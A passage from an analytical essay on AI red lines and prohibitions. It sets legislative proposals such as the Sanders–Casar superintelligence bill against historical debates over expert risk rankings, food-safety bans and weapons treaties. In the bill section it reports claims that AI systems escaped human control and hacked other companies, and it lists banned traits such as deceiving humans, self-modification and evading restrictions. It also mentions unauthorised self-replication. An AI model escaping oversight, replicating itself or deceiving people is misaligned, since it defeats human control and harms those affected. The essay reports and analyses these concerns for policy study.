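| EU Article 5 | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| UNESCO on social scoring and mass surveillance | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| US–China nuclear statement | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Beijing statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
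| Global Call, ten examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Global Call, six domains | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

The bottom four rows are strong evidence that red lines can cover more than what ordinary people find intuitive. Campaigners' lists include self-replication and help with weapons design, which are technical hazards that specialists worry about.

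This is not a trend, though. The Beijing statement came before the EU had formally adopted its Act, and some later lists focus on uses as much as Article 5 does. Global Partners Digital's July 2026 list consists of biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. AI Now Institute's *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* proposes eleven bans, all on uses, including bans on AI that replaces public school teachers, denies health insurance claims or helps to extract oil. Its ban on military applications would cover some AI weapons, but none of the eleven covers loss of control or criminals who use AI to attack computers.

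The proposals seem to differ more by who wrote them than by when they were written. Computer scientists and AI safety groups list catastrophes, while rights groups list practices that harm people now. Of these proposals, the AI Now Institute's rule about teachers probably comes closest to the public's wish to reserve certain jobs for humans.

The Global Call's organisers say that their six domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop, but the same campaign brought the workshops together, and their participants had probably read much the same papers. The results also differed slightly. Participants at the Athens Roundtable, one of the events on the campaign's list, backed red lines in seven domains, including human rights and justice, which is not among the six. Schwab and colleagues found that this omission leaves out eight of the EU's Article 5 bans. The six domains cover 43% of the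 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions, compared with 54% for the Athens domains.

So the campaign's shared priorities are mostly absent from the law, and much of the law is absent from the campaign's shared priorities.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The definition in an earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), was broader. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and any system that could easily be modified to do so.

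The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. The EU's AI Act uses the same number and presumes that a model trained with more operations than that has "systemic risk", but it requires the developer to test the model and report serious incidents, not to stop work. Under the American bill, a person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

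A third part of the bill would ban "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying one's own functions. It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these traits.

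Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw models already in use. The traits on the list include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both. Whether an AI has "greatly" accelerated research is debatable, but the article points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

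The objection is a good one, at least against the claim that the bill targets future machines. The sponsors might answer that they also want to stop today's most advanced systems, and their pause would affect many of those systems. But the pause would end once the new department had its rules in place, while a ban on precursor traits would continue.

The Beijing scientists' list has also become dated. In 2024 they said no AI should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. By September 2026, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. Those incidents may not have caused losses on the scale the scientists had in mind, but AI was plainly gaining the ability.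 Unlike a ban on social scoring, a ban on an ability becomes harder to obey as models improve, and if it comes late it means withdrawing products that people already use.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks it might win some Republican votes. He would first have to define the term, which appears once in the existing bill without a definition.

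Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the full bill, but that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in January 2027 if it hasn't passed. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach". In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

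### Why the law has gaps

Three of the six risks in the table above have few entries in their columns because they are hard to describe as acts. A law can require accuracy, or punish a company that ignores known errors, but it can't usefully forbid the accidental mistakes that make up "false information". Competitive dynamics and power centralization consist largely of lawful decisions, including ordinary purchases, mergers and government contracts.

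Bans can still address some of the causes and consequences. Pausing every large American developer at once would reduce the pressure to race, though it would not restrain Chinese developers without an international agreement. It would also temporarily keep any one company from controlling the most powerful systems. Competition law is a more familiar tool, and Britain's competition authority has committed to monitoring partnerships between AI companies. Schwab and colleagues found only five provisions about assessing the concentration of power, so even measures milder than bans are scarce for this risk.

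Companies and the EU do have rules about dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and misalignment, mostly in the form of thresholds and duties. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set capability thresholds much as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. The senator's office quotes OpenAI's pledge to halt, Meta's pledge to "stop development", and Anthropic's pledge to pause or delay new models if their abilities exceed the available protections.

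Sanders's office says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these pledges. That's too harsh on OpenAI, which did delay parts of its work on Astra. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided for itself that the remaining risk was acceptable. Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also test frontier models before release, but only when a developer lets them, and evaluators say they often get only days. A company can change its thresholds whenever it likes, and thresholds differ between companies.

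The EU imposes firmer duties. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and the EU can fine developers that don't. The EU's code of practice is more detailed and explicitly covers loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, but it binds only the companies that have signed it.

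Governments could ban some of these hazards outright. They could forbid anyone to give an AI system authority over nuclear weapons, release a system that makes unauthorised copies of itself, or sell a model that substantially helps people make biological weapons and lacks reasonable safeguards. Governments have mostly not done this, for several plausible reasons.

Many dangerous abilities are also useful. For example, a model that finds flaws in a browser can help the browser's developers fix them. Global Partners Digital reserves red lines for harms "inherent to a system's purpose", where no safeguard is sufficient. By that test, hacking skill warrants safeguards rather than a ban. The argument against a ban is weaker for self-replication without permission, since it's hard to think of a legitimate customer who needs it.

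Testing is another obstacle, because a regulator enforcing a ban on help with weapons has to know how much a model adds to what its user could already do. Schwab and colleagues found tests of this in only two documents, the EU's code and a British description of how the government's AI Security Institute evaluates models. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies a capability level at which it takes effect.

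Most governments also have no leading AI company to regulate, so they can't intervene during a model's training. They can still control what companies sell in their markets, as the EU does with its rule on nudifiers. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries could close some of these gaps domestically without waiting for a treaty.

The researchers themselves attribute this pattern to existing law. Countries have the most prohibitions in areas where they already had suitable law, such as criminal law or online safety regulation, and the fewest where they had none. A minister who wants to outlaw AI-generated child abuse images can extend an existing offence, but no comparable law limited how good a computer program could be at hacking.

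AI-enabled attacks and criminal misuse topped the Australian and German surveys, so a lack of public fear is a poor explanation for the gap on cyberattacks. If legislators simply banned whatever people feared most, an offensive cyber ban would have been among the first. Public feeling probably helped the nudifier ban, but legislators also had identifiable victims, an obvious offence and a bill already moving through the EU's institutions.

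### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call called for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but even if every step in its proposed timetable had worked, negotiations would only have been starting by then. States might endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July could produce a clear set. By December, the UN General Assembly might welcome those red lines in a resolution and invite negotiations, or a group of willing countries might start negotiating a treaty themselves.

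The campaign's organisers say they held six workshops in five countries within six months and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. But after the Indian summit, Global Partners Digital warned that AI governance was "drifting into a void". A few days before the Geneva dialogue, it was still asking the co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcome.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in September, technology executives urged the UN to act. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the General Assembly that same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His view makes him unlikely to sign a treaty against superintelligence.

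As of 5 December, governments have not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. November's Paris Declaration came closest to a joint statement by willing countries, but it contains no prohibitions, and later that month Guterres called only for talks on managing risk. The EU's two new bans did take effect before the deadline, and one of them, on child sexual abuse material, falls within a domain on the campaign's list.

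## Has expert ranking served regulators better than public concern?

No government has yet chosen its AI prohibitions from an expert ranking of hazards, so nobody can compare such a list with one based on public concern. Environmental regulators have come closest to trying this approach. In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked his staff to compare the major problems the agency might tackle. They published the results in *Unfinished Business* (1987).

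### Thirty-one problems, four rankings

About 75 career managers and experts spent nine months on the comparison. They divided the agency's field into 31 problems, such as abandoned hazardous waste sites, pesticide residues on food, and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Four groups ranked the problems, one by cancer risk, one by the risk of other illnesses, one by damage to ecosystems, and one by effects on "welfare", which meant things like poor visibility and damage to materials. They never combined the four rankings, and no problem ranked high in all four or low in all four.

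The rankings relied on judgement more than the staff had expected. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, gives hazardous air pollutants as an example. EPA had reasonably good data on about 30 of these chemicals, which together posed a moderately high risk to health, but little or no data on hundreds or thousands of others. The staff had to guess whether the 30 were a small part of the danger or the worst of the chemicals, which EPA may have studied first. Morgenstern, who headed EPA's policy analysis office, says that many of the scientists found this disturbing at first but ended up confident in the rankings.

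They also deliberately ignored how easily anyone could reduce a risk, what benefits came with it, and whether the public wanted EPA to act. They chose to ignore whether people ran the risk voluntarily and whether it fell on them fairly, although both help shape lay people's judgements of risk.

Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, set its findings beside polls that the Roper Organization had conducted from 1984 to 1986. These are nine of the 15 problems in his public ranking, which he published in EPA Journal (1987):

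| Problem | Public's rank | EPA staff's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium or low |
| Water pollution | 2 | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3 | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Outdoor air pollution | 4 | High or medium overall |
| Exposure to pollutants at work | 6 | High for health |
| Pesticides on food | 7 | High or medium overall |
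| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 11 | High for health |
| Global warming | 15 | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health |

The row on accidents is less certain than it looks, because two officials in the same office interpreted the same project differently. Morgenstern lists accidental releases of toxic chemicals among the relatively high risks that EPA was neglecting.

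Allen thought the public lacked much of the information that the task force had. He also thought hazardous waste alarmed people because it was intrusive and involuntary, and there was usually a company to blame. Indoor air pollution comes from familiar things like household products, so it is hard to find anyone to blame.

He also suggested that experts think about society as a whole while lay people think about themselves, but his own figures don't fit that very well. In the Roper polls, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health. Most of the people who called it serious must therefore have been worried about others.

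The staff's ranking now looks more accurate than the public's on at least two hazards. The public ranked global warming last of the 15 in the polls, and few people today would rank it last. The task force ranked radon as a high health risk, and EPA now attributes about 21,000 American lung cancer deaths a year to it.

### Where the money went

EPA's effort followed the public's ranking of risks more closely than its staff's ranking. The agency worked hard on waste sites, underground storage tanks and municipal rubbish, which the staff ranked medium or low. It did much less about radon, other indoor air pollution, pesticides and global warming. This was partly because Congress set most of EPA's agenda by law, usually after the public had become alarmed about a particular problem.

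The gap was also likely to grow. GAO's *Meeting Public Expectations With Limited Resources* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, gives EPA's projections of what the whole country would spend on pollution control. Annual costs linked to Superfund, the programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, would rise from $683 million in 1987 to more than $8 billion in 2000, in 1986 dollars, while pesticide control would cost about $1.6 billion that year.

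Morgenstern was careful not to treat this as a clear case of money going to the wrong problems. The staff had assessed the risk that remained after existing controls, so a problem could rank low because EPA had been spending heavily on it. Industrial pollution of rivers was one example, and cutting that budget might bring the pollution back. This explanation doesn't apply to waste sites, where the risk seemed low even without a long history of spending.

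The size of a problem also doesn't determine how much good more spending will do. In a hypothetical case, a $100 million programme would prevent 1% of the 1,000 deaths one hazard causes each year, saving 10 lives, while a $50 million programme would prevent half of the 100 deaths caused by another, saving 50. A regulator who could afford only one programme should choose the one for the smaller hazard. Morgenstern suspected that money would still do more good in the neglected high-risk areas, because the first measures against any problem tend to be the cheapest and most effective, but EPA had not done the analysis to show it. The Delphi study of AI risks also lacks an analysis of how much good spending on each risk would do.

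### A second opinion

In 1989 Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to check the staff's work. The board set up a committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers, which published its conclusions in *Reducing Risk* (1990).

The board praised the project but criticised much of its method. The list of 31 problems jumbled together pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of people exposed to it. The staff had built the list around existing laws and programmes, so they left out habitat destruction and species loss. The board judged these to be among the four most serious ecological problems, along with climate change and the thinning of the ozone layer. An expert ranking can therefore miss a serious hazard if its categories come from existing law.

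The board's health specialists declined to rank health risks because they doubted that anyone could do so with the data available. Instead, they named the four problems with the firmest evidence of high risk: outdoor air pollution, chemicals at work, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water. They left out pesticide residues on food, which had ranked near the top in 1987, because the data were weaker. The board rated groundwater pollution a low ecological risk, as EPA's staff had. The board and the staff agreed about most of the large discrepancies with public opinion, even though the board had little faith in the staff's exact order.

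EPA's expert advisers wrote that public perceptions of risk include values such as justice and equity, which government is bound to protect, and that science "should not be the sole determinant of environmental policy". They recommended that the agency aim for the greatest reductions in risk while weighing the public's concerns.

Reilly enthusiastically took up the cause. In *Aiming Before We Shoot* (1990), his speech launching the report, he described past environmental policy as "ready-fire-aim" and recalled Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan warning him not to let his agency be carried away by "middle-class enthusiasms". For its 1991 budget, EPA assessed how each proposed change would affect risk. Konisky, in *Comparative Risk Projects*, describes similar ranking exercises at state and city level.

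But an administrator could make only limited changes. EPA enforced about a dozen separate laws, and more than 80 congressional committees and subcommittees had a say in environmental policy. According to GAO, the agency could move no more than $1 million between programmes in the same part of its budget without formal approval from Congress. It had no clear authority over indoor air. The ranking changed how officials planned and argued, but it never determined the budget, so we can't use the episode to judge how well a country would do if its regulators followed the experts.

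### Breyer's vicious circle

Stephen Breyer thought officials should have more freedom to follow expert risk rankings. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), published a year before he joined the US Supreme Court, he argued that public alarm pushes Congress into writing rigid laws. Regulators then apply those laws to uncertain science, and the odd results make the public trust regulators even less.

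One symptom was what he called "the last 10 percent", the huge cost of removing the final traces of a pollutant. His best-known example came from a case he had heard as an appeals judge, about a waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was a swamp, so no children were eating its soil, and it was already clean enough for them to eat small amounts on 70 days a year without significant harm. Making it clean enough for 245 days would cost another $9.3 million.

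Breyer wanted a small, prestigious corps of civil servants who could compare risks across agencies and move resources towards the worst ones. They would be somewhat insulated from politics, and he hoped their results would slowly win the public's trust. His examples are good evidence that regulators sometimes waste money, but weaker evidence that his corps would do better, since the rankings it would need were as uncertain as EPA's.

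### Sixty thousand lives

The most quoted figures in this debate come from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Graham and colleagues (1995) collected estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to pollution controls, and calculated the cost of each per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxic substance control, nearly 150 times the medical figure.

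Tammy Tengs and John Graham then took 185 of the measures and asked what would happen if the same money went where it saved the most lives. They calculated that the United States could save another 60,200 lives a year, or save the same number as before for $31.1 billion less. In a popular account published by NCPA, a free-market think tank, Tengs gave the example of radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus. Controlling them cost $2.8 million a year and would save at most one life a decade.

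In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, went back to the studies behind these figures and reported that EPA had never put into effect 79 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. It had rejected many for costing too much and had never proposed others. Tengs said the calculation had assumed no uptake for only 20 of the 185, so she and Graham must have counted at least 59 unused rules as partly or fully in force. One of these was a national ban on asbestos products that a court had overturned. If nobody was spending money on these rules, there was no money to move to something better.

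The phosphorus plants appear on the list five times. Heinzerling also found pairs of very different estimates for the same measure. One analyst estimated that controlling arsenic at glass factories cost $2.3 million per year of life saved, and another estimated $51 million.

Some of her other objections concern what counts as a benefit. The studies ignored illnesses that don't kill and damage to ecosystems, which the Science Advisory Board had considered so serious. They also discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so that a year of life saved *t* years from now is worth

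1 / 1.05ᵗ

of a year saved today. After 42 years that comes to about an eighth. Cancer usually develops slowly and strikes late in life, so discounting makes measures against carcinogens look particularly poor. Over 500 years, a billion deaths would count for less than one death now.

Tengs replied that experts had told her some firms adopt controls voluntarily. She added that medical and safety measures also had benefits she hadn't counted, so the method was not clearly biased against environmental rules. Heinzerling (2002) answered in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response* that firms seldom volunteer to spend millions of dollars per life saved, and that Tengs still hadn't disclosed the uptake she had assumed for each rule. Tengs had more support on discounting, which is standard practice in health economics. Donohue defends it against an earlier article by Heinzerling in *Why we should discount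 the views of those who discount discounting*.

Neither Graham nor Heinzerling was neutral. Graham later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and Heinzerling had testified to the Senate against his appointment. But her point about unused rules is a matter of record, and it undermines the 60,200 figure and probably the $2.8 million median too, because regulators had already rejected many of the most expensive rules in the sample.

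The figure also gave little support to the argument people used it for. Graham told Congress that the existing pattern of spending amounted to "statistical murder", and others blamed regulation for the deaths. But by Tengs and Graham's own numbers, medicine would account for more than half of the extra lives saved. Shifting resources within EPA would save fewer than about 1,200 lives a year, less than 2% of the total, so making EPA follow its experts would have added very little.

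### A ban on any risk of cancer

Superfund required spending on a hazard that people dreaded. The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, is closer to an AI red line because it is an outright ban. It prohibits any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or the risk. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

The ban was popular because people dreaded cancer, but in 1958 there was also a scientific case for it. Nobody then knew how to estimate the risk from a tiny dose of a carcinogen, or whether any dose was safe. It was reasonable to refuse the risk altogether, particularly when the only benefit was more brightly coloured sweets.

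Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, and toxicologists found more substances that caused tumours in animals. By the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to allow a dye called Orange No. 17, whose lifetime cancer risk it estimated at no more than one in 19 billion. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans had faced that risk, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.01. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had no exception for trivial risks, so the dye stayed off the market.

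Banning a dye does little harm, but the clause did more harm when applied to pesticides. It covered residues that became concentrated in processed food, while a more flexible standard applied to raw food. A new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk could be rejected while older, more dangerous ones, approved under laxer rules, stayed in use. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, called this the "Delaney paradox" and recommended a single standard of negligible risk. The clause also applied only to cancer, so a pesticide that damaged nerves was easier to get approved than a slightly carcinogenic one.

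Congress removed pesticides from the clause in 1996 and required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" for them instead. The rest of the ban is still in force. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval for Red No. 3, a food dye that causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the dye doesn't cause cancer that way in humans.

The public did not always support bans meant to protect it. When the FDA tried to ban saccharin in 1977, after it had caused tumours in rats, so many dieters and diabetics objected that Congress stepped in to keep it on sale. People who dreaded cancer in general would accept a small risk of it from a product they liked.

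An AI law could easily repeat the mistake. The Sanders–Casar bill includes deceiving humans among its banned "precursor" traits, and better tests would find that trait in more systems. A company might then keep an old model on the market because nobody had tested it as thoroughly as its safer replacement. A ban on something that comes in degrees needs to set a minimum level of harm or ability.

### Mistakes or values?

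Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the theory of availability cascades, has argued for years that the law should correct this kind of public fear. *Laws of Fear* (2005) describes "probability neglect", in which people react to how bad an outcome would be and hardly notice how unlikely it is. Sunstein thinks officials in a democracy should respect what people value but not their errors of fact, and that cost-benefit analysis helps because it makes everyone look at the numbers. But he also accepts precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, which would include several AI hazards.

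Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues replied in *Fear of Democracy*, a 2006 review of the book. They had surveyed about 1,800 Americans and found that views on risk followed people's ideas of a good society. Egalitarians tended to worry about pollution and guns. People who favoured individual freedom and traditional authority worried less about both, and were more concerned that gun control would leave them defenceless. Kahan and his co-authors therefore saw a fear of nuclear power as partly a judgement about the kind of society that builds reactors. On their view, an official who treats that fear as a miscalculation overrules the judgement without answering it.

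Sunstein answered that a factual mistake is still a mistake even if culture explains it. If a chemical kills two people a year, someone who thinks it kills 2,000 is wrong, whatever their view of the chemical industry.

He seems right about that, but correcting the number doesn't always remove the objection. Sometimes you can check by asking people to suppose their factual worry has been solved. The Harvard survey on automating jobs did roughly this by describing an AI that outperformed people. Much of the opposition disappeared, so that part had been about performance. Moral objections to automating some jobs remained, and safety statistics are unlikely to remove them.

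Kahan and his colleagues conceded that if a fear expresses one group's idea of a good society, a law based on it may impose that idea on everyone else. This is less of a problem for hazards that worry people across the political spectrum, as loss of human control over AI now does in the United States.

Donald Hornstein, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, had already attacked comparative ranking on different grounds. In a 1992 article, *Reclaiming Environmental Law*, he argued that adding up expected deaths hides who dies. For example, two hazards might each kill ten people a year. If one is spread across 250 million people, each person's annual chance of dying from it is one in 25 million. If the other falls entirely on a town of 2,000, the chance there is one in 200. Most people in the town would reject a ranking by total deaths, which treats the two hazards as equal.

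EPA's staff gave a similar reason for ranking waste sites low: few people live near them. In 1987, the year of the staff's report, the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice found that commercial hazardous waste facilities in the United States were disproportionately in Black and Hispanic communities. Some of the concern about waste that looked excessive in a national total was reasonable given who lived near it. AI hazards can be just as concentrated. A biased crime-prediction system might add little to a country's total harm but repeatedly send police to the same few streets.

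Hornstein also objected that risk ranking distracts people from asking whether the risks are necessary. Regulators who compare two pesticides may never consider whether farmers could manage without either. However, someone still has to decide which problem to look at first, and his criticism is more useful as a list of things to add to a ranking than as a replacement for one.

### Acts that wrong people

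Some prohibitions don't depend on anyone's ranking of risks. Suppose a city lowers a woman's social score because she complained about the mayor online, and then refuses her child a place at a good school. She could reasonably say that the city has wronged her by punishing her in one part of her life for lawful conduct in another. She would still have been wronged even if officials showed that the scoring system prevented ten road deaths a year.

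The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights of this sort "side constraints", meaning limits on how anyone may pursue a goal, however good the goal is. On this view, a ban on social scoring is not undermined if experts expect more deaths from cyberattacks, because the ban was never meant to save the most lives.

The EU's actual ban on social scoring is less absolute. It covers scores that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, as in the woman's case, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. To decide whether treatment is disproportionate, a court has to weigh it against the person's behavior.

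The rights-based view gives good support to several other bans in Article 5 of the AI Act. Making a sexual image of someone without her consent wrongs her even if only one person sees it. Harmful manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, and predicting crime purely from a profile treats people as suspects for something they haven't done. A rule against AI systems that pose as humans has similar support, because they deceive the people they talk to. The case for banning emotion recognition at work is more doubtful, and might depend on whether employees can freely refuse it.

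The view doesn't justify banning everything people find repugnant. An adult who knowingly chooses an AI therapist has agreed to it, and strangers' disgust doesn't give them a right to stop her. An AI judge is different because a defendant usually can't choose the court. Many lawyers would say the defendant is owed reasons from a person who can be held to account, though that principle would be harder to defend if an AI made fewer mistakes than human judges.

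The rights-based view gives regulators much less guidance on the hazards at the top of the expert rankings, because most of them are risks. Suppose a company releases a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of helping someone start an epidemic. It is unclear whether the company has wronged everyone on Earth. If any chance of killing someone violates their rights, then so does driving a car. If only a large enough chance does, a regulator has to decide how large, which again requires estimating probabilities and severity. Nozick raised this problem himself and did not find a tidy answer.

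In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) treats physical safety as a condition for a decent and independent life, and considers giving it priority over efficiency, so that people would owe one another as much safety as is feasible. That would be a strong argument for making AI companies pay for safeguards even when the costs exceed the benefits, but it would support a ban only where no feasible safeguard would be enough.

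Behaviour prohibitions also fit awkwardly. An AI system that copies itself without permission hasn't yet wronged anyone, so the case for forbidding it rests on expected harm. Power centralization fits somewhat better, because some philosophers, notably Philip Pettit, hold that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used. But this view is hard to turn into a rule about a particular merger or government contract.

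A list of rights is also not enough for a regulator with ten inspectors to decide whether to send them after nudifier apps or workplace emotion scanners. The regulator needs some estimate of how many people each one affects and how badly.

People who start from rights also disagree about autonomous weapons. Some think a machine that selects and kills a person violates that person's dignity, because no human has considered whether he should die. Others think the most important duty to civilians is not to kill them, so if the machine hit fewer civilians than frightened soldiers would, banning it would be the greater wrong.

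## Why were some weapons banned while others that did as much harm were not?

People argued about whether some ways of killing are worse than others long before autonomous weapons existed, and governments have acted on those arguments several times. In 1925 they agreed not to use poison gas in war. In 1997 a large group of them agreed to give up anti-personnel land mines, which explode when someone steps on them. No treaty bans rifles or artillery shells, which have killed far more people than either. Weapons are easier to study than AI here because we know roughly how much harm each one did and whether governments banned it.

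### The toll and the treaties

| Weapon | Estimated harm | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | About 91,000 deaths in the First World War | Banned its use in 1925 and its possession in 1993 |
| Land mines | 9,000 to 24,000 people killed or injured a year in the 1990s | Banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 |
| Small arms | Roughly 48,000 to 97,000 war deaths in 2003 | Regulated the trade |
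| Explosive weapons | About 36,000 people killed or injured a year, 2011 to 2020 | Promised in 2022 to limit their use in towns |

The gas figure comes from *Chemicals in War* (1937) by Augustin Prentiss, an officer in the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service. He estimated 1.3 million gas casualties, of whom about 7% died. Around nine million soldiers died in the First World War, so gas accounted for about 1% of the deaths. More than half of the gas deaths he counted were Russian, and Russian records were poor, but doubling his count of gas deaths would only raise the share to about 2%. Artillery probably caused more than half of all battlefield casualties.

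The land-mine figures are less reliable. In the mid-1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) estimated that mines killed or injured 2,000 people a month, or 24,000 a year. Researchers at the anti-mine campaign's own monitoring project recorded only about 9,000 casualties for 1999. Many casualties went unreported, so nobody knows how much of the difference was a real fall in casualties.

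The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated that 80,000 to 108,000 people died directly in armed conflicts in 2003 and that small arms killed 60% to 90% of them. Gun murders and suicides would add a much larger number. The charity Action on Armed Violence compiled the figures for explosive weapons from English-language news reports, which miss many incidents. Almost three-quarters of the people it counted were civilians.

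These totals don't show that governments chose badly. Rifles kill so many people partly because every army and most police forces have them, and no government would agree to give them up. The 1% figure for gas also covers only one war. In the 1930s many people expected bombers to drop gas on cities, so the expected harm of leaving gas unregulated would have included that possibility. A fairer test would compare two weapons that did similar harm in similar circumstances, only one of which governments restricted.

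### How gas became taboo

The political scientist Richard Price wrote the standard account of the ban on gas, *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He doubts that gas got its reputation only because it was crueller or less useful than other weapons. Shrapnel is cruel too, but soldiers came to accept it. Price therefore looks for the events and older ideas that set gas apart.

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Few delegates had much reason to object, because no army relied on such shells. The agreement didn't stop Germany from releasing chlorine at Ypres in 1915, but German officials still had to explain why they hadn't broken it. They could point out that the chlorine had come from cylinders, while the declaration covered only shells.

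People also applied to gas an old contempt for poison, which they saw as the weapon of someone too weak to fight openly. After the war, American chemical manufacturers who wanted protection from German imports played up how terrible gas was and how badly the country needed its own industry. This publicity helped convince people that gas was different from other weapons. Governments came to treat not using gas as a mark of civilisation, and this standard gave less protection to people they considered uncivilised. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

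Price's account explains well how a reputation builds up, but it is hard to test because we can't know what would have happened without the Hague conference. Gas also had physical drawbacks that made it easier to give up. The wind could blow it back, and masks soon protected trained soldiers. Still, people's hatred of gas was out of proportion to the number it had killed.

### Making mines a humanitarian issue

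By contrast, armies in the 1980s regarded land mines as legal, defensive and indispensable, although critics had called them barbarous and cowardly in the nineteenth century. Price also studied how campaigners changed the armies' view, and *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) draws on his work to compare the mine campaign with later ones.

Small organisations with staff in the field first published what surgeons were seeing in their hospitals, which gave the first good idea of how widespread mine injuries were. Campaigners added photographs and life stories of people who had lost limbs. They also counted the cost of fields that nobody could farm and of survivors who could no longer earn a living. Studies then cast doubt on the military value of mines, and generals had to justify using them.

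Campaigners also used a technique Price calls "grafting", which means attaching a new cause to a rule people already accept. They compared mines with weapons of mass destruction because both threaten large numbers of people, kill indiscriminately and tend to escape their users' control. Once people accepted the comparison, an absolute ban seemed more natural than more rules about careful use.

Rosert and Sauer note that the campaign presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary". It still worked. More than a thousand organisations joined, Canada offered to host negotiations, and governments finished the treaty in 14 months. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States attended and tried to weaken the text.

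Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied many such campaigns in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). They found that international campaigns do best on issues of legal inequality and of bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short and clear causal chain links the harm to whoever is responsible. In one of their examples, activists managed to blame the World Bank for damage done by dams and roads it had paid for. They had less success blaming the International Monetary Fund for hunger in countries that had taken its loans, because a government's budget and many other decisions came between the loans and the hunger.

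Keck and Sikkink's pattern fits mines, since a soldier buries one and a child steps on it. It also helps explain why guns are harder to campaign against. A rifle may pass from a factory to an army, a dealer and two militias before it kills anyone, and then the obvious person to blame is whoever fired it. But the pattern can't explain why governments restricted napalm in 1980 and not cluster bombs, since both injure people directly when dropped from a plane.

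### Napalm and cluster munitions

Napalm is a jellied fuel that sticks to skin as it burns. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, some of which lie unexploded until somebody disturbs them years later. *Salience and the emergence of international norms* (Rosert, 2018) compares these two weapons because they were alike in most of the ways that might explain a ban. Both killed a large share of the people they hit and left survivors with permanent injuries, and US forces used both on a huge scale in Vietnam.

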